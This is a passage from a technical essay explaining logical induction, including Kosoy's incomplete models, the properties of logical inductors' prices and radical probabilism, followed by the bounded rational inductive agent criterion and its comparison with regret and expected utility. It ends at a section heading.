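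Kosoy also chooses the bets so that the expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and her gamblers wait before betting again when too much is at stake in their open bets. If the model is true, then with probability 1 a gambler's losses are bounded, and its winnings are unbounded if its total bets are. The forecaster uses budgets, weights and a fixed point, much as LIA does, to ensure that no gambler with bounded losses has unbounded winnings. The gambler's bets must therefore have a finite total and shrink towards zero, which happens only if the forecast ends up within about ε of the model. With a gambler for each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the forecast converges fully to the model.

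Kosoy's setting lies between the Bayesian and worst-case settings for judging forecasters. The Bayesian setting, which she calls realizable, assumes that one complete hypothesis is true. The worst-case setting, which she calls unrealizable, assumes nothing about the outcomes, but its guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts because long-term ones provide too little data to learn from. Kosoy assumes that the world satisfies at least one incomplete model. An opponent can then choose any distribution within that model, even one that depends on the forecasts.

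Machine-learning researchers had already studied "sleeping experts", which forecast on some days and abstain on others. When the task is to predict only the next bit, the copying model is a sleeping expert that forecasts every second bit. But an incomplete model can also predict just one property of an observation, for example that the next number will be odd, without specifying the number.

The theorem guarantees that the forecasts will approach the set, but they may not approach the true distribution. In the copying example, forecasts of the first bits could remain very inaccurate unless another model on the list covers them. Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the forecaster would need, so her result is not a practical algorithm.

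### The objection that the weights are a prior

The numbered list of traders resembles a prior, because someone has to choose the order before any evidence arrives, and the order affects what the reasoner believes. LIA's cap on a trader's total profit is about a thousand times higher if the trader is ten places further down the list, so the market may take much longer to correct the error that trader has found. Two logical inductors with different lists could disagree strongly today about the twin prime conjecture, and the criterion would not determine which of them was more reasonable.

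One reply is that the exact weights hardly matter. In Kosoy's version, any positive weights work as long as they keep the gamblers' combined losses bounded. Her proof gives the kth gambler a weight of 1/k², multiplied by 1/b³ for a budget of b dollars. The first factor for the 20th gambler is therefore 1/400, compared with about one in a million in LIA. Her weights add up to almost 2, so they are not probabilities.

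This reply is not enough by itself, because a Bayesian could similarly point out that any prior that gives the truth a positive weight leads to convergence. The traders in an infinite list also cannot all get equal weight, because the weights must have a finite sum.

Bayesian convergence requires one of the weighted hypotheses to be true, while the market's guarantee does not require any trader to be right. A forecaster can meet the Bayesian standard and still do terribly on sequences to which the prior gives very little probability. The logical induction criterion does not refer to the weights. It compares the market with each efficient trader separately, so a trader a million places down the list counts as much as the first. Reordering the list would change LIA's prices but not which markets satisfy the criterion.

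The objection still seems right about early prices. The weights and the choice of which traders to admit are both somewhat arbitrary biases that affect which patterns the reasoner learns first. But the main purpose of a prior is to express expectations about what the world is like, and the weights do not express any.

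## How far a logical inductor's beliefs are Bayesian

A strict Bayesian has coherent probabilities at all times and changes them only by conditioning, which means applying Bayes' rule to a proposition she has just learned. A logical inductor does neither, but its prices share several features with a Bayesian's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues derive these features from the logical induction criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor, not only LIA.

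### Prices that settle down

The price of every sentence converges. If some price did not, it would keep falling below one level and rising above a higher one, for example below 40 cents and above 60. The cautious trader who never holds more than one share could then profit for ever. To keep its orders continuous, the proof has it start buying gradually at 45 cents and start selling gradually at 55. If it already holds H shares, its order is

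(1 − H) × b − H × s

where b rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and s rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60. H always stays between 0 and 1. Each share costs the trader at most 45 cents and sells for at least 55, so it gains at least 10 cents a round and is never more than 45 cents down.

Once prices have settled, other traders can enforce coherence. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 40 for B and 60 for "A or B". Once the deductive process has released enough to rule out both being true, a trader can sell a share in each for a total of 70 cents and buy a share in "A or B" for 60. The shares cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can do the same every day. Similar traders push the price of every theorem to $1 and the price of every refutable sentence to zero. Gaifman's theorem then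 implies that the limiting prices come from a probability distribution over the complete worlds in which the axioms hold, so a logically omniscient Bayesian could have exactly these beliefs.

Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself. Abram Demski, who later worked on logical induction, had already described a computable procedure with this property in 2012. Neither coherence in the limit nor the logical induction criterion restricts the beliefs held on any particular day.

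The more useful guarantee concerns long sequences of related sentences. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, it takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and no general proof covers all inputs. On day n, a logical inductor prices the three possible outputs for input n. The sum of these prices tends to $1, even if the program will not finish for centuries. The same holds for more complicated constraints. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, although the inductor may be unable to tell which three are true. The guarantee requires an efficient program that can write down the sentences and the constraint, but that program does not have to prove anything.

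### Room for doubt

A logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule on a given day, but the price of an independent sentence cannot converge to $0 or $1. A trader could exploit a price converging to $0 by buying shares at ever lower prices, or one converging to $1 by selling shares at ever higher prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how close to zero the limit can be. If a sentence is not refutable, its limiting price is at least

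C × 2^(−k)

where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. A sentence with a 20-bit program therefore has a limiting price of at least about a millionth of C. An unrefuted sentence may end up with a very low price, but only a complicated one can have an extremely low price.

Theories with infinitely many axioms need a stronger guarantee. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, the chance that the first 20 were all true would be less than one in a million, and the chance for the whole list would be zero. A logical inductor's limiting prices instead give a positive probability to all the axioms being true together, for any consistent list that a program can generate. An inductor that starts with only the rules of logic therefore gives a positive probability, in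 the limit, to the standard axioms of set theory all being true, provided that they are consistent.

The limiting prices can also predict observations. Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that the axioms never mention, each standing for one bit of data. On strings of these bits, the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's distribution, the universal semimeasure. It is called a semimeasure because some programs never output another bit, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1.

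The reverse is false, because Solomonoff's distribution does not give every string at least a fixed fraction of its limiting price. Suppose the bits encode the truth values of arithmetical sentences. The limiting prices give a positive probability to the bits describing a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. If Solomonoff's distribution did too, a computer with a supply of random bits would have a positive chance of producing such an extension, which is impossible. This rules out an otherwise natural Bayesian approach to mathematics, in which a reasoner starts with Solomonoff's distribution and conditions on a few more axioms each day. The probability of the axioms would shrink to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities might then misbehave.

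### Conditioning on a new axiom

A logical inductor's conditional prices use the ordinary formula

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

with a cap at 1. The cap is necessary because the inductor may not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. If on day 17 it prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, the formula without a cap gives a probability of 1,200 per cent.

The conditional prices given B may be nonsense early on, but they are themselves a logical inductor for the theory that has B as an extra axiom. A conditional bet shows why this is plausible. Suppose "A and B" costs 30 cents and B costs 50, so the conditional price of A is 60 cents. A trader buys one share in "A and B" and covers the cost by selling 0.6 shares in B. If B is false, the trader breaks even. If B is true, the trader gains 40 cents when A is true and loses 60 cents when A is false, just as if it had bought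 A at 60 cents. A trader who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use bets like this to exploit the original ones. The conversion involves dividing by the price of B, which stays bounded away from zero in the long run as long as B is consistent with the axioms.

The theorem also covers conditioning on a list of sentences that grows by one each day, if an efficient program can write out the list. An inductor that starts with only the rules of logic can therefore become an inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on the axioms of Peano arithmetic. David Corfield's calculation about the truncated cone also makes sense for an inductor, because "the formula is right" and "the formula passes the check" can both have prices strictly between zero and a dollar.

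### Trust in later prices

A Bayesian cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she thinks tomorrow's evidence is equally likely to move her probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer to 0.9 or to 0.3, her probability today must be 0.6.

A logical inductor comes to follow the same rule for changes that result from further thought. It has expectations about its later prices because it also prices sentences about them, such as "the price of A on day 1,000 will be above 70 cents". For any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, the difference between the price of the nth sentence on day n and the price the inductor then expects it to have on some later day, such as day 2^n, tends to zero as n grows. Otherwise, the inductor's own expectations would show that its shares were priced too low or too high.

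A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Roughly speaking, its probability for a sentence, conditional on that sentence later costing more than 95 cents, is at least 95 per cent, even if today's price is low. This cannot hold exactly, because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence on that later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the correct conditional probability is 0.

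Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the result with a weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price rises above a threshold p. Let X be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let E stand for the inductor's expectation today. Then

E(X × w) ≥ p × E(w)

apart from an error that tends to zero. Given that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor's probability for the awkward sentence is about 50 per cent. Given that it will be exactly 50 cents, the probability is close to 0. The inductor can thus trust its later judgment in general while still recognising a case where that judgment is bound to fail.

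### General claims and their instances

Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim confirmed should approach certainty in the claim. Logical inductors do not satisfy this condition. For example, the consistency of Peano arithmetic amounts to the claim that for every n, no proof of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction" tends to $1, even when f grows too fast for anyone to check these instances by day n. But the general claim is independent of Peano arithmetic, so its price converges to something strictly below $1.

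No computable procedure that is coherent in the limit can satisfy Gaifman's condition for all universal claims. Consider the claim that a certain program prints infinitely many 1s, meaning that for every k it prints at least k of them. If the claim is true, each instance can be proved by running the program until it prints the kth 1. Coherence then gives every instance a limiting probability of 1, and Gaifman's condition gives the claim itself a probability of 1. If the claim is false, the program prints a last 1. The statement that no 1 follows it is also a universal claim, and running the program confirms its instances one by one, so it gets a probability of 1 and the original claim gets 0. The procedure's beliefs would therefore converge to the correct answer for every program, which no computable procedure can achieve, by a standard result in computability theory.

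Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a stronger theorem in 2013. They assumed only very weak coherence but added non-dogmatism, the requirement that only proved or refuted sentences have probability 0 or 1. They showed that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that meet these two conditions and Gaifman's.

Logical inductors give up Gaifman's condition and keep the other two. This seems sensible for a reasoner who may later have to consider new axioms, since a reasoner already certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent could not condition on its being inconsistent. The drawback is that the inductor stays permanently unsure of some general truths, even after learning to expect every instance that anyone could name.

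### Changes of mind without a new proposition

The criterion does not require a logical inductor to change its prices by conditioning. Tomorrow's price for a sentence A can differ from today's price for A conditional on the sentences the deductive process releases overnight. In LIA, a price can move just because some traders have run out of money, as in the double-negation example. It can also move because new traders join every day, and one of them may use a pattern in theorems that the process released months ago.

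People also change their minds by finding new connections between things they already know. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, and physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian would have had nothing to update on, because she would have worked out what every theory predicted from the start. Logical inductors at least allow old evidence to change beliefs later. But Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, and describe the case as interesting but unclear.

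### Why the limit would fail the test

A trader could exploit a market that posted the limiting prices from the first day, even though those prices are coherent and give every theorem a price of $1. No computer could post them, because of undecidability, but the definition of exploitation still applies to them.

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be sentences that the axioms leave completely open, whatever the truth of the earlier ones. The extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ would do. The trader proceeds as follows:

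1. The prices of A₁ and "not A₁" add up to $1, so at least one of them costs 50 cents or less. The trader buys a share in the cheaper one, C₁.
2. The prices of "C₁ and A₂" and "C₁ and not A₂" add up to the price of C₁, so at least one of them costs 25 cents or less. The trader again buys a share in the cheaper one.
3. It continues in this way, adding one sentence or its negation each time, and paying at most 12.5 cents, then 6.25, and so on.

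The trader never spends more than $1 in total. Since the axioms leave all these sentences open, there is always a plausible world in which all its choices are right. In that world, n purchases are worth n dollars, so the trader is at least n − 1 dollars ahead. It therefore exploits the limiting prices.

Choosing the cheaper sentence requires a hard threshold, which traders cannot use. This trader can get around the restriction because the prices never move. When two prices are close, it splits its purchase between the two sentences and adjusts its holdings later, using steeper and steeper slopes to tell the prices apart. These corrections cost nothing because it can buy and sell at the same prices every day. It must add new sentences slowly, since each one doubles the number of combinations that its formulas must cover, but it can take as long as it needs. Against a real logical inductor,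 whose prices do move, such corrections can lose money.

No program could generate the trader's chosen combinations without seeing the prices. If one could, the guarantee for infinite lists of axioms would keep the combinations' limiting prices above some positive level, but those prices fall to zero. The trader can identify the world in which its bets win only from prices that no computer could calculate, and no proof will ever show that this world is the real one. The result therefore seems to depend mostly on how generously the definition values open bets, and it does not reveal a mistake in the limiting beliefs.

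A result by a researcher who writes as Diffractor implies that no constant set of prices can be a logical inductor. In an online discussion, one reader found it troubling that a logical inductor's final, perfected probabilities would therefore not qualify as one. Demski replied that he found this puzzling but far from damning. He guessed that it bothers people because learning ought to lead towards a state of maximal knowledge, and he pointed out that logical inductors do come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones.

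Demski also described unpublished work, with most of the proof credited to Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. As he remembered it, any single method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. Constant prices can meet the weaker criterion only if someone chooses them in advance for a particular process, using knowledge of that process instead of learning. Demski thought the original paper should have concentrated on methods that work for every deductive process, in which case the choice between the two criteria hardly matters. This answer is attractive, but he said the theorem might need further technical assumptions and later confirmed that he had not written it up.

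### Radical probabilism

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that conditioning was too narrow an account of learning even for ordinary observations. His best-known example is a person who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose that she raises her probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7. She has not learned that it is green, and she may be unable to state any other proposition that she has learned for certain. Jeffrey proposed that she should carry the change over to her other beliefs with the rule

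new Pr(A) = Pr(A given G) × new Pr(G) + Pr(A given not G) × new Pr(not G)

where G means that the cloth is green. If she thinks the cloth has a 40 per cent chance of selling tomorrow if it is green and an 80 per cent chance if it is not, her probability of a sale falls from 0.68 to 0.52. When the new probability of G is 1, this is the same as ordinary conditioning.

The rule assumes that the glimpse does not change her conditional probabilities of 40 and 80 per cent. Jeffrey later defended radical probabilism, which does not require even this. It holds that a reasonable person can change her probabilities without becoming certain of anything and without a rule that fixes the change in advance.

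Demski has argued that logical induction supports radical probabilism. Logical induction gives a precise standard of good reasoning that allows changes of belief other than conditioning, yet the resulting beliefs still converge and do not drift in a direction the reasoner could have expected. Jeffrey's position permits almost any change of belief, so it is hard to see what would count as a bad one. Logical induction fills this gap by counting a pattern of changes as bad if an efficient trader can exploit it.

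The main argument against radical probabilism is a Dutch book that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose that a customer gives E a probability of 0.5 and gives A a probability of 0.6 if E is true. But if she learns E, she will in fact lower her probability for A to 0.4. A bookie who knows this makes two bets with her today:

- He sells her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and promises a refund if E turns out to be false.
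- He buys from her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is false.

She loses money whether or not E is true. If she learns E, he buys back the first ticket for 40 cents, which puts him 20 cents ahead on that ticket and 15 cents ahead after paying for the second. If E is false, he refunds her 60 cents and gains 5 cents on the second ticket.

Lewis's argument works only because the bookie knows in advance how she will depart from conditioning. If she might just as easily raise her probability to 0.8, he could have to pay 80 cents for a ticket he sold for 60. The argument therefore counts against predictable departures, and logical inductors learn to avoid those. A logical inductor's current estimate of A, averaged over the cases in which it will later accept E, approaches the average price it expects A to have in those cases. It may still raise or lower the price by more than conditioning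 would allow, as long as it has no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### The defence of conditioning as an ideal

A defender of Bayesian updating could still regard conditioning as the ideal that limited reasoners approximate. Logical inductors depart from it because they have not finished working out the logic, and their prices approach coherent probabilities as they continue. Conditioning on a new observation also remains a good way for them to learn. On this view, the incoherence of their prices is not evidence against conditioning as an ideal.

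The defender can also appeal to the complete class theorems of statistics. Roughly, these show that someone who never passes up a plan that is at least as good in every case and better in some will act as if she were maximising expected value under some prior. Demski concedes that such theorems do not remove the need for probabilities. Limited reasoners seldom find a plan with no drawbacks, so they need probabilities to make trade-offs.

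Demski objects that an ideal can be correct and still give little guidance. A limited reasoner cannot measure how far she is from the ideal beliefs without first computing them, and copying only part of an ideal strategy can leave her worse off. Demski compares this to game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player has a reason to abandon. Most games have several equilibria, and knowing that the players are rational does not tell us which one they will reach, or how. Foster and Vohra showed that players who make calibrated forecasts of one another's moves will converge to one kind of equilibrium. Demski considers learning rules like this more relevant to real players than the equilibrium itself. He sees logical induction the same way and gives the limiting probabilities only a minor role.

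The Bayesian ideal does not specify how to correct incoherent prices. When the mathematician who priced geometrization at 60 cents and the Poincaré conjecture at 40 learns that the first implies the second, she must change at least one price to be coherent. She could lower geometrization to 40 cents, raise Poincaré to 60, or set both at 50. Telling her to adopt the probabilities of an omniscient Bayesian would not help, since such a person would already know whether the conjectures were theorems. In LIA, the new prices would depend on which traders had bet on each conjecture and how much of their budgets they had left.

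## The criterion for a bounded rational inductive agent

A logical inductor produces probabilities but makes no choices. An agent that uses these probabilities to calculate each option's expected reward, and takes the option with the highest, can choose badly even when the probabilities satisfy the logical induction criterion, because it never sees what reward the rejected options would have given.

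*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore proposes a separate criterion for how an agent chooses. An agent that meets it is a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Roughly, a BRIA does not overestimate its rewards on average, and it keeps testing any hypothesis that continues to predict higher rewards than the agent expects.

### Options that nobody takes

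In an interview with Filan (2023), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained how testing advice differs from testing forecasts. Someone who doubts a forecaster can record the forecasts without acting on them and later check whether they came true. But someone who ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether the advice was good. A logical inductor can give an untested trader a tiny budget, so that its bets hardly move the prices, and see whether it makes money. An agent can't test advice with so little at stake, because it must either follow the advice or ignore it.

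An agent that can reason about its own choices has a further difficulty, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates with the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. If it already knows that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability 0, and the probability of any reward conditional on taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

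Replacing probabilities with proofs does not help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. Surprisingly, an agent with enough time will prove P:

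1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this about itself.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal theory that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P.

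The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Its claim about the $10 is true only because it never takes the $10, and further thought will not correct the mistake.

An agent that uses a market's conditional prices to choose between $5 and $10 can wrongly take the $5 every day, even if the market is a logical inductor. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It bets on the correct reward conditional on the agent taking the $5, and on a reward of zero conditional on the agent taking the $10. The agent looks at the resulting prices and takes the $5. This cancels all the bets about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A trader with a more accurate view of the $10 gains nothing, because its bets are cancelled too.

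Taking each bill at random now and then would expose the error, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise.

### The definitions

A decision problem is a finite set of options. Each day t, the agent faces a decision problem, picks one option and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Later problems may depend on earlier choices. The paper does not define the reward the agent would have received for picking any other option.

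The agent aims only at today's reward. In Oesterheld's example, a blue box gives a high reward today but keeps rewards low for the next 1,000 days. In the basic theory, the agent should still take it.

Along with its choice, the agent gives an estimate eₜ, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis has the same form. In each decision problem it recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. In chess, for example, an adviser might recommend a knight move and promise 0.6 points on average. The criterion is relative to a set of hypotheses, which could be all programs of 8 megabytes or all programs that run within a certain time limit. The definitions are as follows:

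1. The agent's cumulative overestimation up to day T is the sum of eₜ − rₜ over days 1 to T. The agent "does not overestimate (on average in the limit)" if this sum, divided by T, is at most 0 as T goes to infinity.
2. A hypothesis outpromises the agent on day t if hₜ > eₜ. The agent then rejects the hypothesis on that day.
3. A set M of days is a test set for a hypothesis if the agent chooses what the hypothesis recommends on every day in M.
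4. The empirical record of the hypothesis on M, up to day T, is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the days in M up to T.
5. Let B be the set of days on which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent covers the hypothesis with test set M if either B is finite or the record, read off on the days in B, "goes to negative infinity".

An agent is a BRIA for a set of hypotheses if it does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set, each with its own test set.

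The limit in the first definition means that for any margin, such as 0.01, the average overestimation eventually stays below that margin. The definition allows the agent to underestimate forever.

Coverage requires nothing of the agent if a hypothesis outpromises it on only finitely many days. If the hypothesis outpromises it on infinitely many days, the agent needs evidence against the hypothesis, in the form of a record that falls without limit. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so this takes infinitely many tests. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.3 per test, so its record after 100 tests is −30. If it delivers 0.8, its record stays at 0, and the agent must eventually raise its own estimate to at least 0.8.

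One requirement limits how high the estimates can be, and the other limits how low. An agent that estimates 1 every day covers every hypothesis, since no promise can be higher, but it overestimates unless its average reward approaches 1. If it estimates 0 every day instead, it never overestimates, but it rejects every hypothesis that promises a positive reward.

A hypothesis can specialise, much as a trader can in a logical inductor, by promising 0 on problems where it has nothing useful to recommend. It can't outpromise the agent on those problems, and tests on them can't lower its record.

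### A sure payment or a digit of π

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an agent that chooses, on each day t, between a sure payment xₜ and a bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. By day 100 the bet concerns a digit roughly 10^30 places along, which the agent cannot compute. If these digits behave like fair coin tosses, the bet is worth 1/2 on average. A sensible agent should learn to bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and take the payment when it is above.

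Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The sensible policy earns an average of 0.5 on the days when it bets and 0.6 on the others, or 0.55 overall.

The ban on overestimation rules out an agent that always bets and estimates 0.9, since it earns only 0.5 on average. But the ban by itself doesn't restrict the agent's choices. An agent could take the worse option every day, earning 0.3 and 0.5 on alternate days, as long as its estimates were low enough. The estimates also don't have to relate to the day's problem. An agent that always bets could alternate between estimates of 0 and 1 without violating the ban.

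Now add a hypothesis that always recommends the payment and promises xₜ. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on every test set. A BRIA can therefore reject it on only finitely many days, so from some day onwards the BRIA must always estimate at least xₜ. Since a BRIA must not overestimate, its average earnings must be at least the average payment, 0.45. This rules out the agent that takes the worse option and earns 0.4. However, an agent could still take the payment every day, even when it is only 0.3.

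We can rule this out by adding hypotheses that always recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 1/2. Whenever the payment is 0.3, an agent that always takes the payment and estimates xₜ rejects the hypothesis that promises 0.49. That hypothesis's record stays at 0 if the agent never tests it, and rises by an average of 0.01 per test if the agent tests it repeatedly. The record doesn't go to negative infinity in either case, so the agent can't justify rejecting the hypothesis forever. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49.

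The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least 1/2 on the days when the payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 on the others. To avoid overestimating, it has to earn at least 0.55 on average. Because it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6. It may still choose otherwise on some days, but the fraction of such days must go to zero.

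| Agent's behaviour | Average estimate | Average reward | First requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets, estimates 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | No overestimation |
| Takes the worse option, estimates 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Covering the hypothesis that promises xₜ |
| Always bets, estimates 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Covering the hypothesis that promises xₜ |
| Always takes the payment, estimates xₜ | 0.45 | 0.45 | Covering the hypotheses that promise just under 1/2 |
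| Always bets, estimates 0.5 or xₜ, whichever is higher | 0.55 | 0.50 | No overestimation |
| Takes the better option, estimates 0.5 or xₜ, whichever is higher | 0.55 | 0.55 | None |

The small margin below 1/2 matters. If a hypothesis promised exactly 1/2 for the bet, its record would go up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game and would keep reaching new lows. An agent could then reject the hypothesis infinitely often, each time at a new low, and still cover it. With the margin, the record drifts upwards.

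The argument also requires the choice of test days to be unrelated to the digits. If an agent could choose the test days after seeing the rewards, it could include only losing bets, and the record of the hypothesis that promises 0.49 would fall by 0.49 with each test. Oesterheld and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent to compute each day's list of hypotheses under test within the same time limit as its choices, so an agent that can't predict the digits can't fill its test set with losing days.

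### Why hypotheses make promises

A simpler theory would do without promises and have the agent follow whichever policy has earned more in the past. This resembles the law of effect in psychology, which says that an animal tends to repeat responses that were followed by satisfaction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the simpler theory can fail if the agent tests different policies on different kinds of problem.

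Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy always picks the largest number. A rival policy picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. On poor days the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and on good days they are 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent tests the largest-number policy only on poor days and the rival only on good days, the largest-number policy averages 0.4 and the rival 0.6. The agent would then prefer the rival, even though it never does better on any day and does worse on the good days.

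Promises remove this bias by setting a separate standard for each problem. The largest-number policy can promise 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on good ones. Its record is then 0 wherever a BRIA tests it, so the BRIA can't keep rejecting it on the good days.

Testing at random, as in a clinical trial, would also remove the bias if the random draws were independent of the problems. But Oesterheld and colleagues argue that every deterministic timetable for testing is biased on some sequence of problems. For example, testing one policy on even days and the other on odd days fails if the rewards also depend on whether the day is even or odd.

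### The comparison with regret

Regret compares the learner's reward with what a rival's advice would have earned. This requires every option to have a definite reward every day, even if the learner sees only the reward of the option it took. The requirement is harmless for weather forecasts, since the weather does not depend on the forecast, but it is a problem when the learner's choices affect the rewards.

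Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider environments that react to the learner's past choices. The usual formula for regret compares the learner's results with those of other choices, but assumes the environment would still have reacted to the choices the learner actually made. A learner could therefore keep its regret low by repeating an action that makes every option bad in the next round, because the other choices would appear to do just as badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

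Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the learner with how it would have done if it had followed the rival's choices from the start. But they prove that no learner can guarantee average policy regret that shrinks to zero in every such environment. Suppose a learner's first action is A with probability p. An environment can impose the maximum loss of 1 in every later round if the learner starts with A, and no loss otherwise. The learner then expects to lose about p a round, while a rival that always takes some other action loses nothing. Guarantees become possible if the environment remembers only a limited number of past rounds.

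A BRIA could fall into the same trap and still satisfy the criterion, which depends only on the rewards available on the day of each decision.

Oesterheld and colleagues are more concerned with environments that predict the agent's current choice, as players in a game try to do. In their Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent chooses between a safe option and a tempting one. The safe option always gives a reward of 1/2. The tempting option gives 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, takes the safe option, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets nothing whenever it takes the tempting option.

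A deterministic learner that takes the safe option on a fraction q of days earns q/2 a day on average. Always taking the safe option would have earned 1/2. By the usual calculation, always taking the tempting option would have earned q, because it offered 1 on every day the learner took the safe option. The learner's average regret is therefore at least 1/4, whatever q is. A BRIA that covers the hypothesis "take the safe option and get 1/2" must learn to take the safe option on almost all days, because that option always gives 1/2. This seems right, since the agent can never collect the reward of 1.

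A learner can keep its regret low in this problem by randomising, if the environment can't predict the random draw. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise in this way, because predicting an agent's draw would require exact knowledge of its machine's state and any random input. They still prefer a theory that does not depend on randomisation, and they object to the behaviour that low regret can require.

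Suppose a learner takes the left of two boxes with probability p. The amounts in the boxes depend on p but not on the random draw. The left box contains 1/4 + p/2, and the right box contains p/4 more. A learner that always takes the left box earns 0.75 a day, but its regret is 0.25 a day because the right box contains 1. A learner that always takes the right box has no regret but earns only 0.25 a day, the lowest expected reward for any value of p.

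This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that someone else has predicted. Some philosophers would defend taking the right box, but the objection holds whether or not they are right. If both boxes contain 1/4 + p/2, every learner has zero regret, although one that always takes the left box earns three times as much as one that always takes the right. A deterministic BRIA would have to learn to take the left box, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.75 would be accurate on every test.

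Regret is still an attractive measure when the learner cannot influence the rewards. It also allows guarantees for any given number of rounds, whereas the BRIA criterion applies only in the limit.

### The comparison with expected utility

Another way to supply the missing rewards is to maximise expected utility under a prior. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments, each of which specifies what would follow from any sequence of actions. It averages the rewards over this prior and takes the action with the highest expected total. This gives every untaken action a well-defined value, but AIXI cannot be part of its environment, and no computer could run it.

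An agent could choose badly for a million days and still satisfy the BRIA criterion, so the criterion can't be used to pick an option on the first day, as a prior can. But choosing by a prior may be impossible if the agent must also be logically omniscient. In Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π, the agent would have to calculate the digit.

For the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the advice is contradictory. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to take. If it was about to take the safe option, the tempting one would be worth 1, so it should take the tempting one. If it was about to take the tempting option, that option would be worth 0, so it should take the safe one.

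The BRIA criterion avoids this contradiction because it does not assign a value to options the agent doesn't choose. A promise applies only if the agent follows the recommendation, and the agent can check the promise only by following it.

Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the $5 bill is worth 0.5 and the $10 bill is worth 1, and that a hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises 1. An agent that took the $5 every day and estimated 0.5 would reject this hypothesis every day without ever testing it. Each test would yield exactly the promised 1, so the hypothesis's record would stay at 0. A BRIA must therefore stop rejecting the hypothesis and raise its estimate to 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must then take the $10 on almost all days. Only failed tests can justify rejecting a hypothesis forever, so the agent cannot keep rejecting this one just because it believes the $10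 would bring nothing.

Because the agent relies on actual trials, it must also sometimes follow bad advice. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent has to keep testing it, however badly earlier tests went. Oesterheld told Filan that this is necessary because the hypothesis may only have been unlucky. He accepted that if a hypothesis recommends a disastrous decision, the agent would occasionally make that decision. This is a serious drawback where a single bad choice can do lasting damage, especially as the criterion covers only the reward on the day of the choice.

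## Building the agent by auction, and what it learns

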